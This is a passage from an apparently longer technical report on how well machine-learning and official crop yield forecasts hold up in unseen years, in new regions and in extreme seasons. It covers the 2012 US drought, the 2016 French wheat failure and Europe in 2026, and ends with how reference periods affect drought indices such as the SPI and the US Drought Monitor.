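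Some of the models also used data from the test year, 2012. An adapted version of VITA gives more weight to weather that resembles the dry air of the 2012 growing season, from week 15 to week 35. A forecaster would have had those data in September 2012 but not in June. As described, the method also assigns a weight to samples from 2012, although training reportedly ended in 2011. If training included 2012 yields, the year was not held out. This matters little in practice, since the adapted version scored 0.560 and the original 0.559. The original has a smaller advantage of the same kind, because it was pretrained on weather data from 1984 to 2022, which include the drought but no yields.

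A second adapted model, TrAdaBoost.R2, gives less weight to older data that fit the target period badly. Its R² rose from 0.40 to 0.49 when the researchers limited its weather inputs to evaporation and the dryness of the air and added four earlier bad years to the target data. Limiting the inputs without adding the bad years gave 0.48, while adding the bad years without limiting the inputs lowered R² to 0.37. In another experiment, the researchers added 2012 yields from a few counties to Lasso's training data and gave them a large weight. Twenty randomly chosen counties worked best, but a forecaster would not have their yields until after the harvest.

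The study has no baseline that ignores the weather, such as each county's yield trend extended to 2012. It therefore doesn't show whether the model's R² of 0.14 is better or worse than that of the trend alone.

### Predicting a region the model has never seen

Chakravarty (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Crop Yield Prediction*, tested two neural networks on more than 1,200 US counties. One, GNN-RNN, combines a county's weather over several years with that of its neighbours. The other, MMST-ViT, is a transformer that uses satellite images as well as weather. Both were trained on data from 2017–2021 and used to predict 2022 yields. The counties belong to seven regions that the US Department of Agriculture defines by climate, soil and terrain.

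In one set of runs, each network was trained on a single region and then tested on all seven. For maize, a GNN-RNN trained on the Heartland, in the Midwest, had a typical error of 1.4 tonnes per hectare there and 3.5 in the Prairie Gateway, a hot, semi-arid region of the southern plains. A GNN-RNN trained on the Eastern Uplands had an error of 6.1 tonnes in the Prairie Gateway, more than twice the 2.7 tonnes of that region's own model. How well a model transferred between two regions could depend on the direction. The Eastern Uplands model predicted yields in the Northern Crescent, around the Great Lakes and in the Northeast, slightly better than that region's own model did (1.4 against 1.5 tonnes). The Northern Crescent model had an error of 2.5 tonnes in the Eastern Uplands, against 1.7 for the local model.

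In another set of runs, the networks were trained on six regions and predicted soybean yields in the seventh. The table gives root mean square errors, in tonnes per hectare, for a Lasso baseline and for the network settings that Chakravarty chose for later tests.

| Region left out | Lasso R² | GNN-RNN R² | Lasso error | GNN-RNN error | MMST-ViT error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Uplands | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
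| Heartland | −2.47 | 0.10 | 1.07 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Mississippi Portal | −1.35 | −0.76 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.15 |
| Northern Crescent | 0.10 | −0.29 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Northern Great Plains | −1.42 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| Prairie Gateway | −0.11 | −1.38 | 1.15 | 1.68 | 1.09 |
| Southern Seaboard | −1.06 | −1.66 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

GNN-RNN had a positive R² in three of the seven regions and beat the linear regression in four, while MMST-ViT beat the regression in three. The table omits MMST-ViT's R² because the published values are inconsistent with its errors. In the Northern Crescent, it has the largest error of the three models but a published R² of 0.65. If it was tested on the same counties as the other two models, the spread of yields implied by their results would give it an R² of about −1.2 there.

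These scores probably overstate the models' accuracy somewhat. Chakravarty chose the networks' settings by their results on the left-out regions and Lasso's by its test scores, so the test data influenced the models. The ordinary scores of such networks may also overstate their accuracy. MMST-ViT's developers reported an R² of 0.89 for both crops in four states, but Chakravarty's rerun of the same experiment gave 0.78 for maize and 0.81 for soybeans.

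Researchers often use a hotter region as a stand-in for a hotter future. Testing a Heartland-trained model in the Prairie Gateway exposes it to heat and dry air that it has hardly seen, roughly as warming will do to a model used in Iowa. But the region also differs in ways that warming would not bring to Iowa. Chakravarty points out that many of its farms irrigate, which the weather data do not show, that its land ranges from 500 to 1,700 metres above sea level, and that its yield records are sparser and noisier. The error there therefore reflects both covariate shift and concept shift, and may overstate how much heat alone would harm a forecast.

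Testing a model on a new region may also understate the error that a warmer climate would cause. Farmers on the southern plains have adapted to heat, whereas a record heat wave in Iowa would hit fields planted for Iowa's usual weather. A model that has learned how adapted farms respond to heat could be too optimistic about farms that have not adapted. Failure in a new region is therefore good evidence that a model relies on local regularities, but the size of the error is a poor estimate of the error under a warmer climate. A fairer comparison would use only rain-fed counties and add each region's varieties and sowing dates to the inputs, so that heat was the main remaining difference.

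### One model, three scores

The clearest comparison of the different tests uses data from fields rather than counties. In *YieldSAT*, Miranda, Pathak and colleagues (2026) collected harvest maps from combine harvesters on 2,173 fields in Argentina, Brazil, Uruguay and Germany, covering 2016 to 2024. They matched each map with satellite images and with weather, soil and terrain data, and scored the same networks in three ways. For the ordinary score, they split the fields randomly into ten groups and held out each group in turn. They kept every field whole, so a network could not train on one part of a field and be tested on another, but fields from the same region and year could still appear in both the training and test sets. For the other two scores, they left out one year or one region at a time.

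The table gives the field-level R² of AFF, a network that combines all the data sources and had the best ordinary score on most of the crops.

| Crop and country | Random fields | Unseen year | Unseen region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize, Argentina | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Soybeans, Argentina | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wheat, Argentina | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Maize, Brazil | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Soybeans, Brazil | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
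| Wheat, Brazil | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Soybeans, Uruguay | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Rapeseed, Germany | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Wheat, Germany | 0.74 | 0.19 | −1.85 |

Every score fell when the network had to predict an unseen year or region, and the ordinary score did not reliably indicate the size of the drop. The ordinary score was 0.84 for both Argentine soybeans and Argentine maize, but on unseen years it fell to 0.77 for soybeans and 0.33 for maize. Unseen years were harder to predict than unseen regions in all seven South American datasets, but easier in both German ones. For German wheat, the typical error was 1.0 tonne per hectare on random fields, 1.7 in an unseen year and 3.2 in an unseen region.

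A "region" here means the fields of a single farmer or local data provider, so an unseen region also has different machines and farming practices, and its climate may be much the same. The averages also hide large differences between years. For Argentine maize, the standard deviation of R² across the held-out years was 10.45. Since R² cannot exceed 1, it must have been far below zero in at least one of those years.

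Averaging five separately trained networks helped in some cases. With satellite images alone, it raised the R² of a standard network (an LSTM, which processes a season step by step) from 0.50 to 0.55 on unseen years of Argentine soybeans. A different design that also used the neighbouring parts of each field reached 0.63 with five networks, but 0.66 with one. The researchers call the single LSTM, itself a neural network, their baseline. They do not report how well each field's usual yield would have worked as a prediction.

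Baatz (2025), in *Generalization and Feature Attribution in Machine Learning Models for Crop Yield*, compared two tree methods with two neural networks on a long record of yields in German districts. All four did well when the test districts differed from the training districts only in location, but much worse on years not included in the training data.

Baatz also examined SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Modellers often check whether such explanations make agronomic sense, for example whether summer heat lowers the predicted yield. Models that failed on new years still produced credible-looking explanations, so this check cannot replace a test on unseen years. Gupta and colleagues used SHAP to choose the inputs for their adapted models, but calculated it on years that the model had not been trained on, which is safer.

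### Can the models beat a trend line?

Kallenberg, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the State of AI for Crop Yield Forecasting*, compared learned models with simple baselines on a much larger scale. They used CY-Bench, a dataset of maize yields in 36 countries and wheat yields in 27, across more than 12,000 districts or similar areas. They trained the models separately for each country and ran a walk-forward test on its last five years of data.

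They compare 16 learned models with three baselines. The first baseline predicts each district's past average. The second extends the district's recent trend if it is significant and otherwise predicts the average. The third is LPJmL, a crop simulation run on the same weather data and rescaled to match each district's past yields. The learned models are a linear regression, three tree methods, three tabular foundation models and nine networks that work directly on daily data.

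The table shows the model with the lowest typical error in each group. Errors are percentages of the average yield. The other columns are correlations between predicted and actual yields, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. "Between districts" compares districts within the same year, and "between years" follows one district through the five test years. All figures are medians across countries.

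| Model | Maize error | Maize, between districts | Maize, between years | Wheat error | Wheat, between districts | Wheat, between years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend baseline | 25.4 | 0.71 | −0.27 | 18.3 | 0.73 | −0.46 |
| LPJmL simulation | 34.1 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 23.5 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Tree method | 24.8 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 16.7 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| Tabular foundation model | 24.2 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 15.9 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
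| Network on daily data | 23.0 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 19.5 | 0.77 | −0.05 |

The trend baseline uses no weather data, yet its error for maize is within about 2.5 percentage points of the best learned model's. It does well because most of the variation in yields is between good and bad farming areas, and those differences change little from year to year. It can't tell good years from bad ones, and its forecasts correlate negatively with actual yields across years. One likely reason is that a good harvest raises the next forecast, while the next harvest tends to be closer to normal.

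The learned models distinguished good years from bad ones only weakly. Kallenberg and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted departures from a district's usual yield, pooled over all districts and years. The highest median correlation was 0.16 for maize and 0.18 for wheat, so the predictions accounted for about 3 percent of the variation (the square of the correlation). A warning system depends mostly on this skill, since the people it serves already know which districts usually grow less.

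The study marks many of the learned models' correlations as significantly better than the trend baseline's. Because the baseline's correlations are negative, a model with no skill can pass that test. For example, the best network on daily data for maize counts as a significant improvement with a median correlation of 0.02 for departures from the usual yield. Each district also has only five test years, so chance alone can make its correlation across years high or low.

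The researchers compared the best learned model with the best baseline in each country. The learned model had the lower error in 26 of 36 countries for maize and 21 of 27 for wheat. The median reduction in error was 8.8 percent for maize and 11.9 percent for wheat. This comparison favours the learned models because the researchers chose from 16 learned models but only three baselines. They also chose both by their errors in the test years, whereas a forecaster has to choose a model before the harvest. Even with this advantage, no learned model beat the best baseline in ten of the maize countries.

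The crop simulation, LPJmL, had the largest errors for both crops but the highest correlation between years for wheat. It does not have to learn the effects of heat and water shortage from a few seasons. It ran with one set of global parameters and treated all cropland as rain-fed, so other simulations might do better.

Those results use weather and satellite data for the whole growing season. The researchers also ran the learned models with data from only the first half, which would give several months' warning. Errors rose by at most 1.5 percentage points in the typical country. But the foundation models' correlations between years were lower by 0.12 for maize and 0.13 for wheat, large drops from full-season values of only 0.33 and 0.22. The small rise in overall error is therefore a misleading measure of how early a model can recognise a bad year.

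### Testing for a climate that has not happened

Modellers can only hold out seasons that have already occurred. Chakravarty's data cover six seasons, and Miranda and colleagues' data cover nine. Gupta and colleagues had 32 seasons to train on but only one extreme drought to test on, which counts as one test regardless of how many counties it covered. VITA's lead over Lasso in 2012 could shrink or disappear in a drought that came earlier in the season or brought less heat.

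Testing on the most recent years, as in CY-Bench, measures how well a model predicts yields after a few years of change in climate and farming. Over five years, that change is small compared with the ordinary difference between a wet year and a dry one. A model could pass every such test and still fail gradually over twenty years, or suddenly in the first season hotter than any before it.

A test for warming would hold out the hottest seasons and train only on the cooler ones. Repeating it with different cut-offs would show how quickly the error grows as the test seasons move away from the training data. Only the test on 2012 comes close to this, and it has a single cut-off. Even repeated tests could not cover conditions hotter than the hottest season on record. Two models can agree up to that point and diverge beyond it, as the two ReLU networks did in the previous section's invented example,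 and held-out harvests cannot show which is right.

Maize's response to drought may also have changed since 2012, so a model that predicts that year's yields well may not predict the yields of today's hybrids well. Current models are trained on data that include 2012, which should make a similar drought easier to predict. An equally hard test for them would be a drought worse than the one in 2012.

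## Harvest losses that official forecasts missed

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) made its spring forecast for the 2012 harvest without knowing that summer's weather, and its figure was about a third too high. Modellers who test their models on the 2012 drought already know the weather. Government forecasts like the USDA's use trends, farm surveys, crop simulations and analysts' judgement, not machine learning.

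Official forecasts can miss a harvest loss for three reasons. The damaging weather may come after the forecast, forecasters may misjudge how weather they have already observed will affect the crop, or they may publish too rarely or use data too old to show the loss in time. A better yield model helps only with the second problem.

### The United States in 2012

In May 2012, USDA projected an average US maize yield of 166 bushels per acre (10.4 tonnes per hectare). It took the long-run trend, added a little because farmers had planted early, and assumed normal summer weather. USDA kept this figure in June, then cut it to 146 bushels in July, after weeks of drought and heat across much of the Corn Belt, and to 123.4 in August. The final yield was about 123 bushels (7.7 tonnes), 26 percent below the May projection.

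The August forecast was almost exactly right, because most of the damage was done by then and USDA had better evidence. Through July, USDA adjusts a yield trend for the weather so far. From August, it asks farmers what they expect to harvest and sends staff to count and measure plants in sample fields.

The spring 2012 projection failed because nobody could have known in May how hot July would be. The crop's response to heat was understood well enough, since the regression that Berry and colleagues fitted to earlier seasons came close to total 2012 production once they gave it the weather that actually occurred. However, several machine-learned models did worse in later reruns.

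A trend projection has no weather input, but it still depends on the past climate because it reflects how often bad summers occurred in the years used to fit the trend. If bad summers become more frequent, the projection will be too high on average, and a single bad year is not enough to show this bias. USDA also published only one number, so grain buyers could not tell from it how far the yield might fall.

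### How the European Commission forecasts yields

The JRC forecasts yields for the European Union with a system called MARS, short for Monitoring Agricultural Resources, and publishes them in a monthly bulletin. Its staff run a crop simulation on daily weather across a grid covering Europe. The simulation produces indicators, such as the weight of the growing crop and the moisture left in the soil. Analysts then look for the indicators that best explained past official yields at the same point in the season. In simplified form, the forecast is:

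forecast yield = trend + b × (this year's indicator − its usual value)

The coefficient b is estimated from past seasons. Analysts compare several such equations, consult satellite images, and can fall back on the trend or on similar past years. When the indicator looks normal, the forecast equals the trend. A threat to the crop that the simulation leaves out cannot lower the forecast unless an analyst intervenes.

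### France in 2016

France is the EU's largest wheat producer, and 27 departments in the north and centre grow about two-thirds of its crop. In 2016 the yield there fell 27.7 percent below trend, according to *Causes and implications of the unforeseen 2016 extreme yield loss* (Ben-Ari, Boé and colleagues, 2018). The region harvested about 8 million tonnes less than usual, which reduced France's trade balance by about $2.3 billion. Since 1959 the region's average loss had exceeded 15 percent only once, in the drought of 1976, when it was about 16 percent.

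The table shows the season's weather alongside what forecasters could see. It draws on Ben-Ari and colleagues and on *The extreme 2016 wheat yield failure in France* (Nóia Júnior, Deswarte and colleagues, 2023), a later study of field trials.

| Period | Weather | Crop and forecast |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 2015 | About 3 °C warmer than usual; the warmest December since at least 1958 in all 27 departments | Few of the cool days that wheat needs to develop |
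| January–March 2016 | Mild and wet | Thick growth by the end of winter |
| April | Rain close to average | No sign of trouble |
| May | Wettest May since at least 1959, with 4.4 mm of rain a day | Plant weight at flowering within 10% of normal |
| June | Persistent rain and the weakest June sunlight on record | Regional experts worried about flooding and leaf disease |
| Just before harvest | Rain and low light until early July | Forecast of 7.23 tonnes per hectare, close to the five-year average |
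| From mid-July | | Actual yield about 2 tonnes lower |

Most experts expected a near-average crop until the harvest was under way. This was reasonable until the end of May, because the plants were of normal weight and contained more nitrogen than usual. But by the end of June, most of the damaging weather had happened, and forecasters had the rainfall and sunlight figures.

Nóia Júnior and colleagues used trials of 221 wheat varieties at eight research stations between 2014 and 2019 to work out how that weather had affected yields. A wheat yield is the number of grains multiplied by their average weight. Grain number depends mostly on conditions around flowering, and grain weight on conditions in the weeks that follow. In 2016 there were up to 40 percent fewer grains, and they were up to 30 percent lighter. A field with both losses at their largest would yield 42 percent of a normal crop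 (0.6 × 0.7).

The researchers fitted regressions relating the shortfalls in grain number and weight to indices of rain, light, waterlogging and disease. They then replaced one index at a time with its value from another year to see how much of the loss disappeared. Weak sunlight around flowering accounted for 31 percent of the loss, and rain damage to the flowers for 19 percent. While the grain was filling, waterlogged soil that deprived roots of oxygen accounted for 26 percent, leaf diseases for 11 percent, and ear blight, a fungal disease of the wheat head, for 10 percent.

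These shares are imprecise. The team repeated the fitting 1,000 times, but each regression used only 16 trial results, and heavy rain and weak sunlight tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The timing is more certain. About three-quarters of the loss came from rain, cloud and waterlogging from late May onwards.

Ben-Ari and colleagues give the autumn a larger role. Across 58 harvests, they found that a wet spring did more harm after a warm December. A lack of cold is an unlikely cause, because most French varieties need only about 40 cool days and had those by the end of winter. Spring varieties, which need none, also lost about 20 percent nationally. The researchers suggest that fungi and pests survived the mild winter and then spread in the rain. Disease explained only about a fifth of the loss in the field trials, which limits how much fungi and pests can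 account for. But those trials cover just six harvests and can't show whether warm autumns matter over the longer run. Both research teams attribute the loss to a compound extreme.

Each part of a forecasting system like MARS was prone to missing the 2016 harvest loss. Most crop simulations represent heat and water shortage but not flooding or disease, so a very wet May does little harm to the simulated crop. Nóia Júnior and colleagues tested this with one such simulation, separate from MARS. After they calibrated it on the harvests of 2014, 2015, 2017 and 2019, it overestimated yields in 2016 and 2018, both years of heavy disease.

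Past yields were no more useful for forecasting. Only three earlier springs (1983, 2000 and 2012) had been similarly wet, and Ben-Ari and colleagues do not include any of those years among the bad harvests they name. Analysts also appear to have trusted fungicides to control disease, but septoria, a leaf disease, appeared in 91 percent of the trial plots, and ear blight, which is normally rare, appeared in 27 percent.

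Some of the missing information was already public. Each French region has a monthly plant health bulletin, and the state regularly updates its data on floods and river levels. Ben-Ari and colleagues recommend turning these local reports into a consistent dataset that forecasters can use during the season. This would have addressed the forecasters' main mistake in 2016, which was misjudging weather already on record.

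### Could a model have given warning?

Ben-Ari and colleagues also built a model that flags years like 2016. It is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability p of an event:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁D + b₂R + b₃(D × R) + …

D is the number of December days with a maximum between 0 and 10 °C, and R is the rainfall from April to July. The product D × R lets the effect of a wet spring depend on how many such days the previous December had. The remaining terms cover November rain and June night temperatures. The researchers fitted one version to "severe" losses, with yields more than 10 percent below trend, and another to "extreme" losses, with yields more than 15 percent below.

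With average spring rain, the fitted probability of a severe loss rises from 12 to 20 percent when the number of cool December days falls from 20 to 10. If the following spring is also much wetter than usual, the probability is 51 percent.

When fitted to all years from 1959 to 2016, the model gave the typical department a 39 percent chance of an extreme loss in 1976 and a 33 percent chance in 2003, two of the worst harvests. The usual rate is about 8 percent. This is a weak test because those years were in the training data, yet the model still put the chance of an extreme loss in 1976 below half.

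They then refitted the model without the 2016 data and applied it to that season. The average probability of an extreme loss was 71 percent, about nine times the usual rate. There are several reasons to doubt that this was a successful warning.

The main weakness of this test is that the researchers, as they acknowledge, chose the inputs using data that included 2016. Only the coefficients were estimated from earlier years. A forecaster in 2015 would have had to pick December cool days out of many monthly and seasonal weather variables without knowing that they were about to matter. A fairer test would choose the inputs again using only harvests up to 2015 and check whether the same ones were selected.

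The probabilities are also inconsistent. For 2016 the model gave a 46 percent chance of losing more than 10 percent of the crop and a 71 percent chance of losing more than 15 percent, which is impossible because every loss above 15 percent is also above 10. The researchers fitted a separate version of the model for each threshold, without a constraint to keep the two consistent in a season unlike any in their training data. The result therefore supports the claim that the risk was far above normal, but not any particular percentage.

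Timing also limits the model's value, because its rainfall total runs to the end of July, after the harvest had begun. The variants that use only May or June rain still need June's temperatures, so they could have produced a warning at the start of July, about two weeks before the harvest began. That is too late to change anything in the field, but importers in North Africa, where France sells much of its wheat, could have used the warning.

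A forecaster who reasoned from similar past years would have had little cause for alarm. The years most like 2016 in autumn temperature and spring rainfall combined were 2007, 2012, 2001 and 1995. Of these, the study lists only 2007 as a year with a bad harvest.

So a good model fitted before 2016 might have lowered the forecast at the end of June, but there is little evidence that anyone would have built one. Such a model could help in future seasons like 2016. Ben-Ari and colleagues expect more of these seasons because projections from 13 climate models show fewer cool days in December and little change in spring rain, but they do not estimate how many. In the 1950s, a December with as few cool days as in 2015 had a chance of about 2 percent. The chance is now about 6 percent and would reach about 12 percent by 2100 even if countries cut emissions steeply. With very high emissions, such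 a December would be normal by 2070. Nóia Júnior and colleagues also project more frequent extremely low yields.

The logistic model will also have problems in that climate. If most Decembers have fewer cool days than almost any in its training data, it will be extrapolating nearly every year. Farmers may also change varieties or fungicides, and the coefficients estimated from 1959 to 2016 would then describe varieties or treatments no longer in use.

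### Europe in 2026

Ten years later, the JRC's maize forecast fell during a summer of heat and drought. The June bulletin forecast an average EU yield of 7.38 tonnes per hectare, up from 7.30 in May, according to *欧盟作物监测机构预测 2026年欧盟谷物玉米单产为每公顷7.38吨* (2026) on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. Agrodigital's *La sequía reduce el rendimiento del maíz en la UE* (2026) reported that by late August the forecast was 6.61 tonnes, 7 percent below the average of the previous five years and 5 percent below July's forecast. That implies a July forecast of about 7.0 tonnes. The table compares these forecasts with USDA's in 2012.

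| Forecast month | US maize, 2012 (t/ha) | EU maize, 2026 (t/ha) |
|---|---|---|
| May | 10.4 | 7.30 |
| June | 10.4 | 7.38 |
| July | 9.2 | about 7.0 |
| August | 7.7 | 6.61 |
| Final yield | 7.7 | not yet known |

The July figure is uncertain. ПРАЙМ's *Урожайность зерновых в ЕС снизится на 1% из-за аномальной жары* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of the July bulletin, put the maize harvest 6 percent below 2025's. If that refers to yield, the July forecast was about 6.7 tonnes, and most of the cut came a month earlier than the table suggests.

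Abnormal heat set in around the middle of June, and the JRC raised its maize forecast on about 22 June. The increase was less of a mistake than it looks, because the heat and drought did most of their damage while the crops were flowering and forming grain, according to Agrodigital's *Francia e Italia, en rojo en el mapa europeo de cosechas* (2026), and maize in most of Europe flowers in July. The JRC already reported the damage in its July bulletin, and in August it reported that the damage had worsened. As in the United States in 2012, the forecast fell as the weather arrived. Cooler, wetter weather was on its way by the end of August, but the JRC warned that it would come too late to make up the losses.

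The EU average also obscures larger misses in some countries. In August the JRC expected yields more than 10 percent below average in France, Germany, Italy, Czechia and Hungary. The worst-hit zone produces about 54 percent of the EU's maize. The JRC expected yields more than 10 percent above average in Romania and Bulgaria, which partly offset the losses. An importer who buys mainly from France needed the French figure, which fell much further than the EU average.

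Some of the delay in 2026 came from publishing schedules. The *Short-term outlook for EU agricultural markets in 2026* (2026), which the Commission's Directorate-General for Agriculture and Rural Development published in July, forecast cereal production close to the five-year average. As Income Magazine's *Comisia Europeană* pointed out, the outlook used information only up to mid-June, so it left out the heatwaves that were harming farmers across Europe by the time it was published. The lag mattered little at first for cereals as a whole, which the July MARS bulletin still put only 1 percent below average. Wheat and barley ripen earlier than maize and had escaped the worst of the heat, but readers who relied on the outlook would have missed the damage to maize.

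The grain trade's own forecasts changed more. *Summer drought and heat impacts on European harvests*, by the British think tank Energy & Climate Intelligence Unit (ECIU), compares the June and September forecasts of COCERAL, the European grain traders' association. Between the two, COCERAL cut its forecast for the grain harvest of the EU and the UK by 16.7 million tonnes. France accounted for 5.8 million tonnes of the cut, nine-tenths of it maize. In Austria, the forecast maize yield was 7.2 tonnes per hectare, compared with 11.4 harvested in 2025.

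The cut is the difference between two forecasts, and not all of it comes from the weather. Part of Germany's reduction, for example, reflects a smaller planted area. ECIU still treats the cut as a measure of the damage from heat and drought.

Britain is the clearest case of slow revision. COCERAL cut its UK forecast by 3.0 million tonnes and its wheat yield from 7.95 to 6.82 tonnes per hectare. Most of the cut came after its July edition, though it included damage that had already happened in June. On 25 September, ECIU's *UK faces worst harvest on record after summer drought* (2026) estimated a British harvest of 19.4 million tonnes of cereals and oilseed rape. Earlier forecasts by USDA and COCERAL had been 2 to 2.6 million tonnes (10 to 13 percent) higher. India's government likewise lowered its 2022 wheat estimate only after a March heatwave had passed.

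European forecasts were still falling in October, when USDA cut its estimate of the EU maize crop to 48 million tonnes, according to 东方财富网's *欧洲玉米和小麦期货上涨 美国农业部下调欧盟谷物产量预期* (2026). Summer had ended weeks earlier, and only field reports could still change the figure.

Comparing forecasts with a recent average makes these losses look smaller than they are. The JRC uses the average of the previous five years, which for 2026 includes 2022, when Hungary's maize yield fell to 3.4 tonnes per hectare. Hungary's statistics office called that unprecedented in more than 50 years. The JRC's August 2026 forecast for Hungary was 3.85 tonnes per hectare. In Britain, four of the five worst harvests since 1984 have come since 2020, two after extreme rain and two after drought. As more such years enter the average, it falls, and a poor harvest looks closer to normal.

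## Drought measures when normal rainfall changes

Drought indices, like the five-year averages that forecasters use for harvests, compare a season with past years, so the result depends on which years the analyst chose. If those years were wetter than today's climate, seasons that are now ordinary count as droughts. If they were mostly recent dry years, a season that ruins crops can look normal.

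### How the SPI turns rain into a score

To calculate the SPI for January to March in one district, an analyst takes four steps:

1. Add up the rain that fell in the three months. The result will be an SPI-3. Analysts also use windows from one month to a year or more, because a short dry spell harms topsoil while reservoirs respond to longer ones.
2. Collect the January-to-March total for every year of the reference period. Comparing like months keeps the ordinary dry season from counting as a drought.
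3. Fit a smooth curve to those totals. The usual choice is the gamma distribution, which cannot go below zero and has a long tail of very wet years.
4. Find F(r), the share of the curve at or below this year's total r, and convert it to standard deviations with Φ⁻¹.

The conversion makes places comparable, because −2 means equally rare conditions in a desert and a rainforest. It also discards the amount of water in millimetres, which is what a crop responds to.

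The gamma distribution cannot handle rainfall totals of exactly zero, which occur in very dry places. *TailWeather* (2026), a global dataset for training machine-learned weather models, fits a mixed distribution instead. In the usual version, the cumulative probability of a rainfall total r is F(r) = q + (1 − q)G(r), where q is the share of reference years without rain and G is the gamma curve for the other years. If 30 percent of past Januaries were rainless, another rainless January gets F = 0.3 and an SPI of about −0.5, so the index cannot show a drought even when no rain falls.

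The SPEI, a related index, starts by subtracting from rainfall the water that heat, sun and wind could evaporate, so it can register drying caused by warming even when rainfall stays the same. In practice, this subtraction can make little difference. In Bangladesh, year-to-year changes in potential evaporation explained only 4 to 5 percent of the variation in the SPEI over windows of three to twelve months (Ahnaf and Sarkar, 2026, *Evaluation of machine-learning and deep-learning SPEI drought forecasts against persistence across timescales*).

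### One season, three scores

This invented example uses a bell curve instead of a gamma distribution to keep the arithmetic simple. A district's seasonal rainfall used to average 100 mm and now averages 80 mm, with a standard deviation of 20 mm in both periods. This year the district received 60 mm.

| Reference period | SPI of a 60 mm season | Rainfall at an SPI of −1.5 | Chance of less rain than that in today's climate |
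|---|---|---|---|
| Old years only | −2.0 | 70 mm | 31% |
| Old and recent years in equal numbers | −1.3 | 56 mm | 12% |
| Recent years only | −1.0 | 50 mm | 7% |

If the analyst keeps the old reference period, an SPI of −1.5 or below now occurs in almost one year in three, compared with one year in 15 in the old climate. An aid fund or insurer that pays out at −1.5 and budgeted for one payment every 15 years would soon run out of money.

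Updating the reference period solves the budget problem but can make a yield model wrong. Suppose maize in this district fails below 70 mm of rain. Against the old reference period, 70 mm is an SPI of −1.5. A model trained on the old scores still predicts failure correctly on that scale, although such low values are now far more common, which is covariate shift. Against the recent reference period, 70 mm is an SPI of −0.5. The same model predicts that the crop will survive at −0.5, so it misses the failure. Changing the scale has created concept shift, even though maize responds to rain exactly as before. A yield model is therefore safer with rainfall in millimetres, or with an index whose reference period never changes.

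### How many years to use

Longer records reduce sampling error. With 30 years of data from an unchanging climate, the estimate of where −1.5 lies has a standard error of about 0.27, so the true frequency of a "one in 15" drought could easily be anywhere from one year in 9 to one in 26. With 90 years, the range narrows to between one in 11 and one in 20.

Guidance from the World Meteorological Organization favours using about 60 years of data or more for drought indices, whereas climate scientists define normal weather by 30-year averages that they update every decade. In 2022, researchers at the Montana Climate Office tested whether longer records give more accurate results. They generated artificial rainfall from known distributions, so they knew each season's true Standardized Precipitation Index (SPI), and then estimated the SPI from records of different lengths. In an unchanging climate,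 the typical error was 0.16 with 30 years of data, 0.11 with 60 and 0.08 with 90.

When the distribution then drifted as real rainfall had at Clemson University in South Carolina, the error was 0.18 with 30 years of data and 0.49 with 90, because the older years came from a climate that no longer existed. The best record length varied by place. It was below 30 years for the one-month SPI in Spokane, Washington, and above 30 in Cedar Rapids, Iowa.

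They also used rainfall measurements from 1,934 US weather stations to compare the SPI calculated from at least 70 years of data with the SPI calculated from the most recent 30. Recent summers scored as drier with the long record than with the short one across much of the Southwest and Southeast, and wetter in the Midwest and Pacific Northwest. In the most severe droughts, with a long-record SPI below −2, the long record gave the drier score at 65 percent of stations for one-month rainfall and 57 percent for three-month rainfall.

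Part of this last result is probably an artefact of record length. A severe drought is one year in 30 in the short record but one in 70 or more in the long one, so it has more influence on the curve fitted to the short record and looks less extreme there. If rainfall is normally distributed, this alone changes a score near −2 by about 0.1. The same effect would also help explain why very wet spells looked wetter on the long record at around 90 percent of stations. The regional averages over all summer days are better evidence of a changing climate because they do not select extreme days.

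The Montana team recommends a moving 30-year window. The main objection is that such a window forgets. A recent reference period leaves out major droughts that came before it and may miss natural swings that last decades, as Lisonbee, Parker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prioritization of Research on Drought Assessment in a Changing Climate*. That can make it harder to recognise a rare event with serious consequences. (Two of the paper's many co-authors are from the Montana office.)

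Another option is to keep all the years but let the fitted curve change over time. *Space time modeling for drought classification and prediction* (2025) does this with generalized additive models, a kind of regression that fits smooth curves. Lisonbee and colleagues think such models are hard to build into national monitoring systems. In much of Africa there are fewer options, because CHIRPS, the rainfall dataset behind many food security forecasts, starts only in 1981.

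### The US Drought Monitor

The US Drought Monitor is a weekly map with five classes, from D0 (abnormally dry) to D4 (exceptional drought). It uses no machine learning. The people who draw it use their judgement to weigh dozens of indicators, including rainfall, soil moisture, snow and reservoir levels, and more than 400 experts review each draft, according to Smith (2024) in *The U.S. Drought Monitor is a critical tool for the arid West*. The US Department of Agriculture uses the classes to decide which livestock farmers receive drought payments.

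Each US Drought Monitor class has a guideline frequency. D4 is meant for the driest 2 percent of conditions, D3 for the next 3 percent and D2 for the 5 percent after that. In *Emergent Trends Complicate the Interpretation of the United States Drought Monitor (USDM)*, Li, Smerdon and colleagues (2024) measured how often each class occurred between 2000 and 2022. Some places spent up to 18 percent of that time in D4, nine times the guideline. In a presentation of the results, Li and colleagues showed that D4 became significantly more frequent in Nevada, Utah, Arizona, Colorado and New Mexico, while D2 and D3 became less frequent in Idaho, Wyoming, western Montana, Georgia and the Carolinas.

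The 18 percent figure is less informative than it looks because it comes from the worst-affected places and amounts to about four of 23 years, which one long drought could account for even in an unchanging climate. The trends in soil moisture, temperature and the dryness of the air are stronger evidence because they agree with the map across whole regions. Li and colleagues therefore concluded that the Monitor describes real conditions accurately. They question whether a drought class defined by its rarity still makes sense where it has become common, and they acknowledge that natural variation may explain some of the drying.

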